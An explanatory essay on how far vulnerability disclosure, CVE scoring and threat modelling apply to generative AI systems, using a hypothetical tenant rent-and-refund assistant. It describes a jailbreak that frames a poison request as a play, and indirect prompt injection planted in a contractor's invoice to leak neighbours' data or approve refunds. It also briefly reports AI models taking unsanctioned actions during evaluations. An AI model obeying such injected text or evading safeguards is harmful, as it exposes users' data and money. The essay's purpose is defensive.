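# How far conventional vulnerability management applies to generative AI models and their safeguards

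## How software vulnerabilities are managed, and what a generative AI system consists of

Vulnerability management is how software makers and their customers deal with vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that someone can exploit to break a system's security. Over several decades it has become an established cycle, supported by a shared public catalogue of known flaws, a common severity score, and conventions about who tells whom about a flaw and when. Generative AI systems, which use a model trained on large amounts of data to produce text, images or code, also have weaknesses. Users get chatbots to give help that the developers meant to withhold, and text hidden in an email can redirect an assistant that processes it. National cyber agencies, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), are trying to manage these weaknesses with their existing methods. Specialists disagree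 about how well those methods fit, and much of the disagreement depends on how the cycle works and which parts of an AI system are ordinary software.

### One flaw, from discovery to patch

In a hypothetical example, a company sells billing software to housing associations, whose tenants use it to look up their rent statements. One page displays the statement whose number appears in the page's address. The programmers forgot to include the code that checks whether a visitor is logged in, so anyone who opens the address sees the statement.

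*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the response to a software vulnerability into reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. The process could begin when a tenant notices that an old link still works after she has logged out. CERT/CC notes that the phases sometimes recur or change order, for instance when several recipients of a report each have to validate it.

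She reports the flaw privately and agrees to keep quiet until the company has had time to fix it, an arrangement known as coordinated disclosure. To help finders reach the right person, the NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, a short guide for organisations that have no reporting process yet, recommends publishing a contact in a file called security.txt, kept in a standard place on the website. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the NCSC based the toolkit on two years of running its own reporting services. The toolkit's model report form requires the affected asset, a description of the vulnerability and the steps to reproduce it. Severity, impact and the finder's name are optional. The toolkit's sample policy says the demonstration must be "benign" and "non-destructive", so the tenant opens her own statement while logged out and leaves her neighbours' alone. The policy also commits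 the company to reply within five working days and to aim to triage the report, or sort it by urgency, within ten.

An engineer then follows her steps, sees the statement and confirms the report. If nothing had appeared, the company would have asked her for more detail. In the NCSC's scheme, a report stays "new" until someone completes this check, and after triage it goes to a team for repair. The organisation can close a report as remediated, duplicate, out of scope or "informative", which means the report contains useful security information but the organisation does not intend to act on it.

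Next the flaw gets an identifier in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the organisation whose remit best covers the product, often its supplier, gets the first chance to assign one. If the flaw is already public and that organisation declines or does not respond within 72 hours, the decision passes to the organisation above it in the CVE hierarchy. MITRE, the American non-profit that assigns identifiers when no one else will, warns that a request may be delayed if it lacks a product name, a version, a problem type, a description or a reference. The number of identifiers depends on how many separate repairs the company has to make. If the page with tenants' addresses lacks its own login check, that is a second vulnerability and gets a second identifier. If both pages rely on the same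 broken login module, there is only one vulnerability and one identifier. An assigner who cannot tell which case applies should issue a single identifier.

The company also scores the flaw, most often with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Under version 3.1, a flaw typically scores 7.5, or "high", if anyone can exploit it over the internet, without an account or special conditions, to read confidential data but not alter it.

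The fix is a few lines of code that check, before the page loads, that the user is logged in and that the statement belongs to them. The engineer repeats the original steps and gets a login screen, and the company may invite the tenant to try as well. The company then releases a new version with an advisory that lists the affected and corrected versions. The CVE record has to appear within 72 hours of the disclosure. Until the housing associations install the update, anyone who reads the advisory knows where their systems are vulnerable. This is why the finder and the supplier try to have the fix ready before they publish.

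### CVE and CVSS as institutions

MITRE launched the CVE Program in 1999 with US federal sponsorship (MeriTalk), and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now oversees it. Other organisations assign most of the CVE identifiers. CISA (2025) counted more than 460 numbering authorities, including software suppliers, researchers and national response teams. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, owns CVSS. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records.

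This system is under strain. According to NIST (2026), CVE submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same period a year earlier. NIST staff added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still fell behind. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to records that meet criteria for widespread impact, and it has moved its backlog from before March into a "not scheduled" category. Help Net Security reported the change under the headline *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). AI accounts for part of the volume, because advanced models are good at finding flaws in code. According to SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026), the catalogue had gained more than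 67,000 entries in 2026 by 18 September and was on course for about 96,000 by the end of the year.

Many vulnerabilities get severity scores late or not at all. IT Pro's *The CVE system isn't working* cites research by Sonatype, a software security company with an interest in the subject, which found that 64% of 1,552 open-source vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 had no severity score from the national database. The mean delay before scoring was more than six weeks. Funding for the CVE system is also insecure. SC Media notes that CISA extended MITRE's contract in 2025 one day before it was due to expire.

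NIST used to calculate its own severity score for every entry, but it no longer routinely does so when the submitter has supplied one. This small change may be the one at NIST that matters most to anyone who wants to put AI flaws through the same system, because the submitter is often the company that made the product. The score for a flaw in an AI product would therefore often be the developer's own, with no second score unless somebody requests one.

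The CVE rules do not exclude AI. Numbering authorities must not base their decision solely on the type of technology, and the rules list artificial intelligence and machine learning among the examples. A weakness in a product counts as a vulnerability if someone can exploit it to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data, or to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". This definition leaves a lot to judgement. Under one rule, getting past a detection product should not normally count as a vulnerability unless the product explicitly claims to detect the pattern it missed. A filter that screens a chatbot's input for dangerous requests looks much like a detection product, so on a strict reading many ways around it would not qualify. Under another rule, however, an authority that cannot reach a clear decision after an honest effort should assign an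 identifier, so that people can at least discuss the problem under a common name.

### What the cycle assumes

The rent-statement flaw was easy to handle because it met five assumptions that the cycle makes, mostly without stating them.

The fault was in one page of one product, in versions the company could list. A CVE record must name at least one affected product, and the rule about separate repairs makes sense only if an engineer can tell where one fault stops and the next begins. Some faults in conventional software lie in a shared specification that nobody can implement securely. The CVE rules then give the specification's flaw one identifier, however many products inherit it, and the flaw can still be traced to a specific document.

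The same input gave the same result. The engineer opened the link while logged out and saw what the tenant had seen, and after the repair the same test showed that the vulnerability was gone. Some ordinary bugs are harder to reproduce, appearing once in a thousand attempts, because they depend on two processes colliding at the wrong moment. Once engineers find the cause, though, they can read the code and check that the collision can no longer happen.

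CERT/CC describes the remedy for a vulnerability as ideally a software patch, though it allows for other mechanisms. Under the CVE rules, if a fix is incomplete, the remaining insecurity may count as a new vulnerability. CERT/CC and the CVE Program both recognize that patches can fail, but they treat a failure as something a better patch will correct.

An assessor could rate the vulnerability's severity before it had hurt anybody. The code showed that the page could display rent statements but not change them, so two competent assessors should give similar ratings.

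The last assumption is that an attacker causes the harm. The CVE definition depends on exploitation, and so does NCSC New Zealand's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, which covers weaknesses that could compromise a network, system or data "if exploited". Suppose the billing software had an arithmetic error that overcharged every tenant by ten pounds. The error might well do more damage than the missing login check, but it would be handled as an ordinary bug rather than reported as a vulnerability.

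### The layers of a generative AI system

Now suppose the billing company adds an AI assistant to its portal so that tenants can ask about their rent in plain English. The assistant has several layers, and some are much more like the page with the missing check than others.

The central component of a generative AI system is the model, a very large collection of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters using enormous quantities of text until the model predicts text well. The training data therefore determines much of what the model does, and no programmer writes its behaviour line by line. The model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words; "overpayment", for example, might become "over" and "payment". It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, the surrounding software picks one, and the process repeats. Most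 products pick with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers.

The prompt is everything the model receives before it produces an answer. In the portal, this means the company's standing instructions (keep to questions about rent, never discuss other tenants), the conversation so far and the tenant's latest question. The model receives all of these as a single sequence of tokens.

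Safeguards are meant to stop the model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. The developer builds some into the model by training it further on examples in which the right response is to refuse. Others are outside the model, such as a classifier, which is a separate model that scores questions or answers and blocks the suspicious ones. The NCSC uses "safeguard bypass" for any input or method that gets a model past these measures. A jailbreak is a safeguard bypass carried out by the model's user. For example, a tenant might get the assistant to explain how to make a poison by presenting the request as a scene from a play.

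Retrieved documents give the model information it did not learn in training. When a tenant asks about a repair charge, the software searches the association's files, finds the tenancy handbook and the contractor's invoice, and pastes passages from both into the prompt. This exposes the system to prompt injection, an attack in which the model follows untrusted text in its input as if it were an instruction. For example, a dishonest contractor could add a line to an invoice telling the assistant to include other tenants' details in its reply. This attack is indirect because the contractor puts the text in a document the system will later retrieve, without interacting with the assistant.

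Tools let the system act. The model outputs structured text that names a tool, such as "look up account" or "issue refund", and ordinary code carries out the request. An agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools. Given a tenant's complaint about an overcharge, an agent might find the account, check the sums, issue the refund and email the tenant without staff involvement. The code behind each tool can impose its own limits. For example, the refund tool could reject any refund above fifty pounds, whatever the model outputs. Security engineers call this kind of restriction a deterministic control.

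The last part is the hosting software, which consists of the web pages, the login system, the database and the servers that run the model. It is conventional code with conventional flaws. The page that stores a tenant's past chats could lack a login check, just as the statement page did, and the company would deal with that flaw in the same way.

Different firms often control different layers. The billing company would probably rent access to a model from a large developer. It could rewrite its instructions, tools and web pages in an afternoon, but it could not retrain the model. A finder who saw the assistant misbehave might not know which firm to tell. If the company used an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, it could alter its own copy, but the original developer could not update the copies that other people run.

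*Securing AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was an early attempt to apply existing disclosure policies to machine-learning flaws. It identified four differences from ordinary flaws. Patches tend to fix the flaw only partly and can be expensive or greatly reduce performance. Many systems may be inherently vulnerable, because the vendor cannot or will not patch them. A weakness may exist only in one user's adapted copy of a model. Finally, working attacks were brittle and more useful as warnings than as threats. This last finding is probably the most outdated, because the obstacles CSET had in mind included changing light and redundant sensors, which hinder attacks on camera systems but not text attacks on chatbots.

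### The NCSC and the AI Security Institute

The NCSC, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, is one of two British bodies that work in this area. Its work is largely operational. It publishes security guidance, takes vulnerability reports, runs a free service that warns organisations of threats, and handles nationally significant incidents. The number of these incidents more than doubled in 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*.

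The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a UK government research organisation that tests advanced models and their safeguards. Its own website places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, while the government's page *AI Security Institute* places it in the Cabinet Office. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it (Silicon Republic, *UK’s AI Safety Institute renamed to reflect new focus*). In a statement to the UK Parliament, he said that it focused on serious AI risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. AISI sees models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes a letter of September 2026 in which AISI said that no organisation outside the United States had access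 to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

The NCSC is concerned with the security of systems in use, including AI, and AISI with what advanced models can do and whether their safeguards hold. Both remits cover incidents in which an AI agent does damage. In October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan asked both bodies to work with the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport on ways to contain such incidents. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget that followed set aside £40 million for a separate National Agentic Security Unit to investigate them.

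The NCSC's nearest counterparts abroad are CISA in the United States and the cyber security centres of Australia, Canada and New Zealand. AISI's nearest counterparts are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, and the Australian AI Safety Institute. In May 2026, AISI and the Australian institute agreed to share research and information on what frontier models can do. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* also mentions the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a wider group through which such institutes exchange testing methods.

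## The view that generative AI is software and established security practice applies to it

The NCSC, CISA and many of their counterparts abroad treat a generative AI system as software with some unusual weaknesses that its makers and operators should secure much as they would any other software. The NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published in November 2023 with CISA and agencies from 16 other countries, describe "novel security vulnerabilities" that developers have to consider alongside standard threats. On this view, existing methods can absorb the new vulnerabilities. Developers add some entries to the threat model, and add the model and its prompts to the list of assets, but most of the work goes on as before. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) also classes AI security as a subset of cyber security, and the government wants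 AI firms to read it as an addendum to its code for software in general.

### The case for the fundamentals

Attackers mostly use old methods. The NCSC's Annual Review 2026, *State of the Cyber Nation*, published on 3 November, covers the year to the end of August. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026), the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in that year and gave support in 337 cases, 80 of them nationally significant. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began when attackers exploited a public-facing application, phished someone, misused a valid account or exploited a remote service. All four methods would work against the billing company's rent assistant. Someone with a stolen administrator's password could read every tenant's chats and rewrite the assistant's standing instructions without typing a prompt.

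These figures cover incidents of every kind, though, and do not show how often attackers got in through a model. They would look much the same if prompt injection were easy but few attackers had used it yet.

The Review's main message, quoted in *NCSC Annual Review* by techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, is that "AI did not create these cyber security weaknesses; it revealed them." techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026) adds that none of the AI use the NCSC observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. Both statements are about attackers who use AI against ordinary systems, so they are good evidence that companies should patch their servers but weak evidence about attacks on chatbots. The NCSC's own wording is fairly careful. Its *Why 'building strong foundations' has never mattered more* (2026) calls the fundamentals the best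 way to repel "many of the commodity attacks we see today", meaning cheap, off-the-shelf attacks.

The argument from infrastructure is stronger, since nearly everything around the rent assistant's model is conventional code. The model itself also poses a conventional risk, because it arrives as a file, and loading a file from an unknown source can run an attacker's code. The Guidelines therefore tell developers to treat third-party models as untrusted code, scan them and open them in isolation. Software teams already know how to take these precautions with other people's code.

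Supporters of this view also point out that firms often don't use the security measures they already have. In May 2025 the NCSC's *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'* predicted that AI developers would almost certainly put speed ahead of sufficient security. A year later British ministers wrote to businesses that the technology was changing but the targets were often the same. The science and technology department listed those targets as unpatched systems, weak credentials and poor governance (DSIT, 2026). Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, told the defence think tank RUSI that far too many significant incidents are still possible "because the fundamentals are not in place" (RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026)). After AI models took unsanctioned actions on the open internet during evaluations in 2026, Ollie Whitehouse,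 the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that established fundamentals remained essential but that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough. Firms that neglect the basics would probably neglect a new discipline for AI as well, which is a good reason to start with the basics but does not show that the basics are sufficient for a model.

The Review also brings the NCSC's long-term plan for ordinary software somewhat closer to what a company has to do with a model it cannot patch. According to techUK's summary, people cannot manually find and patch every flaw as fast as machines discover them, so the NCSC wants technology that rules out whole classes of vulnerability and limits the impact of those that remain. A flaw like the missing login check still gets a patch. In the meantime, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, Horne recommends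 starting with Cyber Essentials, the government's certificate for basic protections, and building from there.

### The 2023 Guidelines, stage by stage

The Guidelines are for "providers", meaning organisations that develop or commission an AI system and put it into service under their own name. The billing company would be a provider even though it rents its model. The Guidelines cover all machine learning, and CISA (2023) stressed that they apply to every type of AI system, not just the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the contributors. The Guidelines describe what a well-run project does and impose no legal duties.

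In secure design, the provider first asks whether AI suits the task. The provider then models the threats to the system, including the effects on users and wider society if an AI component "is compromised or behaves unexpectedly". If the AI can trigger actions, such as changing files, the provider restricts which actions are possible and adds fail-safes outside the AI where necessary. Users have to opt in to riskier capabilities. The choice of model is also a security decision, because simple models are easier to interpret than large, complex ones. This advice is of limited use to a company that wants a fluent chatbot, since fluency comes from large models.

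During secure development, the provider holds its AI suppliers to the same standards as other software suppliers and keeps an alternative ready for critical systems. It tracks its models, data, prompts and logs as assets, and can restore a known good version after an attack. It documents where the training data came from and how the system might fail, and records cryptographic hashes, short codes that show whether a file has changed. The Guidelines warn that technical debt, the later work that today's shortcuts create, is likely to be high in AI because development is fast and the field lacks settled protocols.

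Secure deployment adds access controls for the model, the data and the training pipeline. The provider also has to monitor the questions people send, because an attacker with enough answers may be able to reconstruct the model or some of its training data. It assumes that incidents will happen and plans for them. It releases the system only after a security evaluation, which can include red teaming, where testers act as attackers. Safety tests are outside the Guidelines' scope, so a test of whether the rent assistant would explain how to make a poison is borderline or out of scope, although an earlier passage calls for "effective guardrails around model outputs" if necessary.

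In secure operation, the provider monitors the system's inputs and outputs, within the limits of privacy law, and installs updates automatically by default. AI changes the usual update routine because a new model or an edited prompt can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change, so the provider treats a major update like a new version and tests it again. The provider also gives security researchers consent to look for vulnerabilities and report them. Any bulletins it publishes about them should include "detailed and complete common vulnerability enumeration", which suggests that the agencies expected AI flaws to be catalogued in the usual way.

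The passage on responsibility may be the most significant. Customers who rent a model usually cannot see enough of it to judge the risks, so the agencies want suppliers of AI components to take responsibility for security further down the supply chain. When a supplier cannot mitigate a risk, it should explain to customers the risk they are accepting and advise them on safe use. The customer may therefore get only a warning, whereas in the conventional cycle the supplier is supposed to deliver a patch.

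### From a British code to a European standard

The UK government turned this advice into a list of requirements in its Code, published on 31 January 2025 after a consultation in which 80% of respondents endorsed the plan. The Code has 13 principles in five phases. Four of the phases resemble the stages of the Guidelines, and the fifth covers the end of a system's life, when its owner has to dispose of the data and the model securely. The Code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but it is voluntary, so even the requirements apply only to firms that choose to follow it.

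Three groups carry out most of the tasks: developers, who create or adapt a model or system; system operators, who deploy it in their own infrastructure; and data custodians, who control who may use the data and keep it accurate. One firm can belong to more than one group. The company that made the rent assistant's model is a developer. The billing company is an operator and probably also a developer, because it built the system around the model. The housing associations look like data custodians, because they decide how others may use their tenants' records. Firms that sell models without developing or deploying them are probably out of scope.

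Developers have the longest list of requirements. They must document their design and the origin of public training data, test systems before release, and supply security patches "where possible", with a contingency plan for when a patch is not possible. If they cannot resolve a threat, they must tell the operators, who must tell the end-users. Operators must run their own tests before deployment, prepare recovery plans for attacks on AI, explain how they use people's data, and give notice before they change the model. Custodians have fewer requirements, and their main task is to make sure that the system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data.

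The government planned from the start to submit the Code to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. ETSI published it as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. After an approval procedure that began in September, ETSI adopted the text as a European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December. According to CADE (2026), a digital policy project, the standard has a stronger status than the specification because national standards organisations formally reviewed and approved it. The requirements barely changed during this process. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) keeps the 13 principles in almost the same words and adds notes on how developers and operators correspond to the "providers" and "deployers" of the EU's AI Act.

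National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Companies remain free to ignore the standard, and the Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations. Customers may be able to make companies follow it, however. The standard recommends that anyone who uses an outside provider ensure the provider adheres to it, and a housing association could write that into its contract with the billing company. The billing company would probably find it harder to get the same promise from a large model developer. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC's 2026 advice on agents uses the standard as the source of good practice.

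### Three requirements applied to the rent assistant

One provision requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the access to other systems that it needs to function, and to assess the risks of that access. The assistant needs to read the statements of the tenant who is logged in. It would not be enough to use the simplest setup, a database account that can read everything and an instruction telling the model to stick to the current tenant. To meet the requirement, the company's code takes the tenant's identity from the login session and returns only that tenant's records, whatever account number the model outputs. A line planted in an invoice could still cause the model to generate a query for the neighbours' details, but the query would not return them. Of the three requirements, this one carries over best to generative AI, because an engineer can test the control in the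 ordinary way and expect the same result every time.

Another provision requires developers and operators to publish "a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy". The billing company already has one for its web pages and could meet the requirement by extending it to the assistant. The policy would work well for a report that the chat-history page lacks a login check, but it would give staff little help with a report that a tenant had talked the assistant into explaining how to make a poison. The standard does not define "vulnerability" or specify whether the second report qualifies, so the company has to decide. It also needs a way to pass reports on, since the fault may be in a model it cannot retrain.

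The third provision requires operators to log "system and user actions" to support compliance, investigations and the repair of vulnerabilities. For a web page, it might be enough to record who opened which address and when. For the assistant, the company would want to record the question, the passages retrieved, the versions of the model and its standing instructions, every tool request and the final answer. Because the model's answers vary, the log may be the only proof that a fault happened. The log will also contain a lot of personal information about tenants, which could be stolen if the log is poorly protected. Providers should treat logs as sensitive data, according to the Guidelines. Under the standard, operators "shall" keep logs but only "should" analyse them, so a company could comply fully without anyone reading its logs.

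### How other agencies frame the risk

CISA, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI endorsed the 2023 Guidelines. The agencies differ mostly in emphasis.

CISA concentrates on the supplier. Under the "secure by design" principles it wrote with the NCSC and others, software makers should take ownership of their customers' security, be open about problems and make security a priority for senior management. Because these principles depend very little on how a model works, they apply to model developers as readily as to other software makers, but they offer only limited guidance on jailbreaks.

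NIST divides the subject between several documents. Its Secure Software Development Framework, which the Guidelines follow closely, is for software in general. Its AI Risk Management Framework covers AI-specific risks to individuals, organisations and society, and the UK Code refers readers to an appendix of that framework for examples. A third document classifies attacks on machine learning and ways to mitigate them. NIST's approach is compatible with the NCSC's but gives more space to how AI differs from other software.

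The BSI has published introductions to attacks on machine learning and to the risks of large language models, as well as a catalogue of criteria that assessors can use to evaluate the security of an AI cloud service across its life cycle. In 2025 the BSI and ANSSI published *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*. Under zero trust, no user or component gets access just because it is already inside the network, and the two agencies apply this principle to the model too. They recommend tight permissions, isolation and human oversight. These are established practices, but the agencies start by expecting that the model will sometimes do the wrong thing.

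The EU's AI Act is the only one of these texts with the force of law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the measures must address poisoned training data, tampered components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not mention prompt injection, though a court could easily interpret the phrase about inputs to include it. This duty will bind providers once the Act's high-risk rules take effect. An assistant that only explains rent statements would probably not count as high-risk, so even in the EU the billing company might have no duty under Article 15.

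### Whether the measures work on a model

An obvious objection to all of these documents is that they tell a company what to do without telling it how well the measures work on a model. EN 304 223, for example, requires that developers and operators "shall ensure" that AI systems can withstand adversarial attacks, but it does not specify how many attacks, of what strength, or how often the system may fail. This omission would hardly matter for the missing login check, since the page either shows the statement to a stranger or does not. It matters for refusals because they can work on some attempts and fail on others. Two developers might both train their models to refuse dangerous requests and test them before release, yet users might get past one model on every fifth attempt and the other on every five-thousandth. Both developers would have met the requirement to test, because it has no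 pass mark.

The standard's choice of examples makes the problem worse. Under the standard, threat modelling should address attacks such as data poisoning, which corrupts the training data, and model inversion and membership inference, which extract information about it. These risks are real, but they are not the ones a company with a rented chatbot is most likely to face. The introduction cites indirect prompt injection as a reason why AI needs special attention, but none of the provisions mention it. The provisions mention guardrails, the standard's word for safeguards, only once, in a list of things that developers should document. A company could therefore follow the standard closely and still learn little about whether its chatbot's safeguards work.

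The agencies concede part of this in the standard, which warns that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" despite the controls. Security engineers call this residual risk, and the standard leaves each operator to decide how much to tolerate. For the rest, the agencies want more evidence. ETSI has a companion document, TS 104 216, on how to evaluate AI systems against the provisions, and the standard recommends independent testers with relevant skills. The NCSC is also promoting Principles Based Assurance, which techUK says should move buyers from one-off compliance checks towards evidence about security outcomes that stays useful as threats change. The Annual Review similarly advises boards to ask for measurable improvement and not just check that a policy exists.

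This is a reasonable answer for technology in general, which is what the NCSC's scheme is for. For a model, it depends on being able to measure how much a given safeguard reduces an attacker's chance of success, and the standard does not provide a way to do that. An assessor visiting the billing company could say with some confidence whether the assistant's permissions were tight and its logs complete. The assessor could not say with the same confidence whether the model would keep refusing, and could report only which attacks the testers had tried and how often they had worked.

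## Threat modelling and assurance applied to a generative AI system

An assessor's findings depend on what the testers tried, so somebody must first decide what is worth trying. Engineers do this with a threat model, a structured account of what a system must protect, who might attack it, by what routes, and which controls address each route. Testing and review then provide assurance, which is evidence that the controls work as claimed.

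Suppose the billing company extends its rent assistant so that it can read tenants' messages, search the company's documents, look up the tenant's account and issue refunds of up to fifty pounds. A large developer hosts the model, and the billing company has fine-tuned it (trained it further) on two years of its staff's replies to tenants. If a tenant writes in to say she has paid twice for a lock repair, the refund assistant can check the contractor's invoice and pay her back without involving anyone at the company.

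### Assets and trust boundaries

The company starts by listing its assets. Most are the same as for any billing system: the money, the tenants' records, the passwords and keys, and the logs. The company also lists the assistant's standing instructions, the documents it searches, the staff replies used in training and the fine-tuned model itself. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends that teams also list less tangible assets, such as users' trust and the integrity of an agent's actions, because teams often under-protect them. If the assistant wrongly tells a tenant that she has no right to a refund, it harms her and the company even though no data has leaked.

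Microsoft recommends deciding at this stage which actions the system should never take. For the refund assistant, a sensible rule would be to send money only to the account that paid. An engineer can write that rule into the refund tool's code.

Next, the engineers draw the system as boxes, with arrows for the data moving between them. They mark the trust boundaries, the points where data passes from people or programs the company trusts less to parts of the system it trusts more. Tenants' messages cross one at the web portal, and contractors' invoices cross another when they enter the document store. The company's server sends the assembled prompt to the developer's machines and gets text back. That text goes to the tools, where ordinary code turns it into account look-ups and payments. The staff replies also crossed a boundary months earlier, when they entered the training data.

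The tools should handle text from the assistant as untrusted input, just like text typed by a stranger, because a contractor's invoice may have influenced it. The boundary in front of the tools is easy to overlook because the assistant belongs to the company.

Most conventional software can enforce the boundaries its engineers draw. When the portal searches its database for a name, well-written code sends the command and the name separately, so the database treats even a command typed into the name box as a name to search for. The refund assistant's prompt, however, is a single sequence of tokens, and the model has no reliable way to keep the company's instructions apart from everyone else's text. Microsoft calls the code that assembles the prompt "a first-class security boundary". The description is fair because this code can choose what to include and label where each passage came from,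 but it can't enforce the boundary once the passages are in the prompt.

### STRIDE on the refund assistant

STRIDE, a scheme from Microsoft, names six classes of threat. Engineers go through the diagram and ask how each could arise at each part. Software can do some of this work. In Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a security blogger's tool automatically identified 96 threats to one system. The blogger found the list repetitive but useful, because it included issues that people might not think of. Sophos' *Unravelling the attack surface of AI systems* applies the same six classes to AI systems in general. For the refund assistant, a first pass might look like this:

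| Class | Meaning | Example | Usual control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone else | A thief logs in with a tenant's stolen password and asks for a refund | Two-step login |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | An intruder rewrites the standing instructions | Access controls, and hashes that reveal a change |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | A tenant denies requesting a refund she received | A log that users and staff cannot alter |
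| Information disclosure | Exposing data to the wrong person | The assistant quotes a neighbour's statement | A look-up tool that returns only the logged-in tenant's records |
| Denial of service | Making the system unusable | A script sends thousands of long messages and exhausts the budget for the model | Limits on length and frequency |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | A tenant obtains a refund that only a manager may approve | A fifty-pound cap in the refund tool's code |

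All of these controls predate generative AI, and an engineer can build and check them much as they would on any other system. A company that implemented only the controls in this table would deal with a large part of its risk.

The scheme is harder to apply when the attack goes through the model. Suppose a contractor also rents a flat from one of the housing associations. He adds a line to an invoice telling the assistant to approve any refund he requests as a tenant. Elevation of privilege probably fits best, since he uses the company's power to approve refunds. The attack also resembles tampering, but he was entitled to upload the invoice and nobody altered it afterwards. It resembles spoofing too, because his text passes for the company's instruction, but he logged in under his own name. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) uses the same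 label for inputs crafted to make a model misclassify something, on the grounds that the attacker "is now in control of your model".

With ordinary software, an engineer who saw that label would look for a missing permission check. The model has no such check to repair, so the engineer has to add one downstream of it. For example, the refund tool could refund a duplicate charge only if the accounts database shows two payments for the same job. The invoice may still mislead the model, but the refund would depend on the database.

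Repudiation is also harder to address than it looks in the table. An ordinary log would accurately show that the contractor asked for a refund and the tool paid it, and the entry would look normal. To find out why the assistant agreed, an investigator would also need the retrieved invoice passage. Microsoft recommends adding a signal when untrusted data has influenced an output.

None of the six classes obviously covers a tenant who gets the assistant to explain how to make a poison. He has not stolen, altered or blocked anything that belongs to the company, and the likely victim is someone who never used the system. The company could stretch elevation of privilege to include this, but a separate row for misuse would be clearer. Microsoft would also add accidental harm, such as a clerk relying on a confident but wrong answer. The six classes don't cover this because they were designed around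 attackers.

Teams usually rank the threats they have listed by multiplying impact by likelihood. Microsoft argues that this fails for very large systems, where a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day worldwide. It prefers to rank threats by impact and use likelihood only to choose the response. This argument is stronger for the model's developer than for the billing company, which has 3,000 conversations a day and would see a one-in-a-million failure by chance about once a year. But an attacker who finds wording that triggers the failure can use it repeatedly, so the failure's frequency in normal use is a poor guide to the risk of a deliberate attack.

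Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* recommends mostly familiar controls. They include isolating outside text from the system's instructions, limiting each tool's permissions, asking for confirmation before high-risk actions and keeping an audit trail. Microsoft acknowledges that these controls add delay and work. If a clerk has to approve every refund, the company loses much of the benefit of the assistant, and a busy clerk may start approving refunds without looking. The NCSC's interim advice on agents, as Professional Security describes it, adds a sandbox that controls what the agent can communicate with, and a way to halt the agent immediately. On the diagram, the halt mechanism belongs in ordinary code in front of the tools, where it works whatever the model outputs.

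### What the AI-specific catalogues add

STRIDE helps a team ask questions, but it is less useful if nobody on the team knows how people attack models. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is a public catalogue of such attacks, linked to ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of what intruders do in ordinary computer networks. ATLAS organises attacks by tactic (the attacker's intermediate goal) and technique (a way of reaching that goal).

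Release 2026.07 has 16 tactics, 14 of which are cross-referenced to ATT&CK. This is some evidence that generative AI is software with a few additions, but it is weaker than it looks because goals such as getting in, staying in and stealing data would apply to almost any target. Differences are more likely to appear in the techniques.

The two tactics without a counterpart are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. The first covers getting any kind of access to a model. The second covers preparing an attack for a particular model, which can include building a stand-in model to practise on. The contractor could test his wording at home on an open-weight model, and the company's logs would show nothing until the finished invoice arrived. MITRE warns that such offline preparation is difficult to mitigate.

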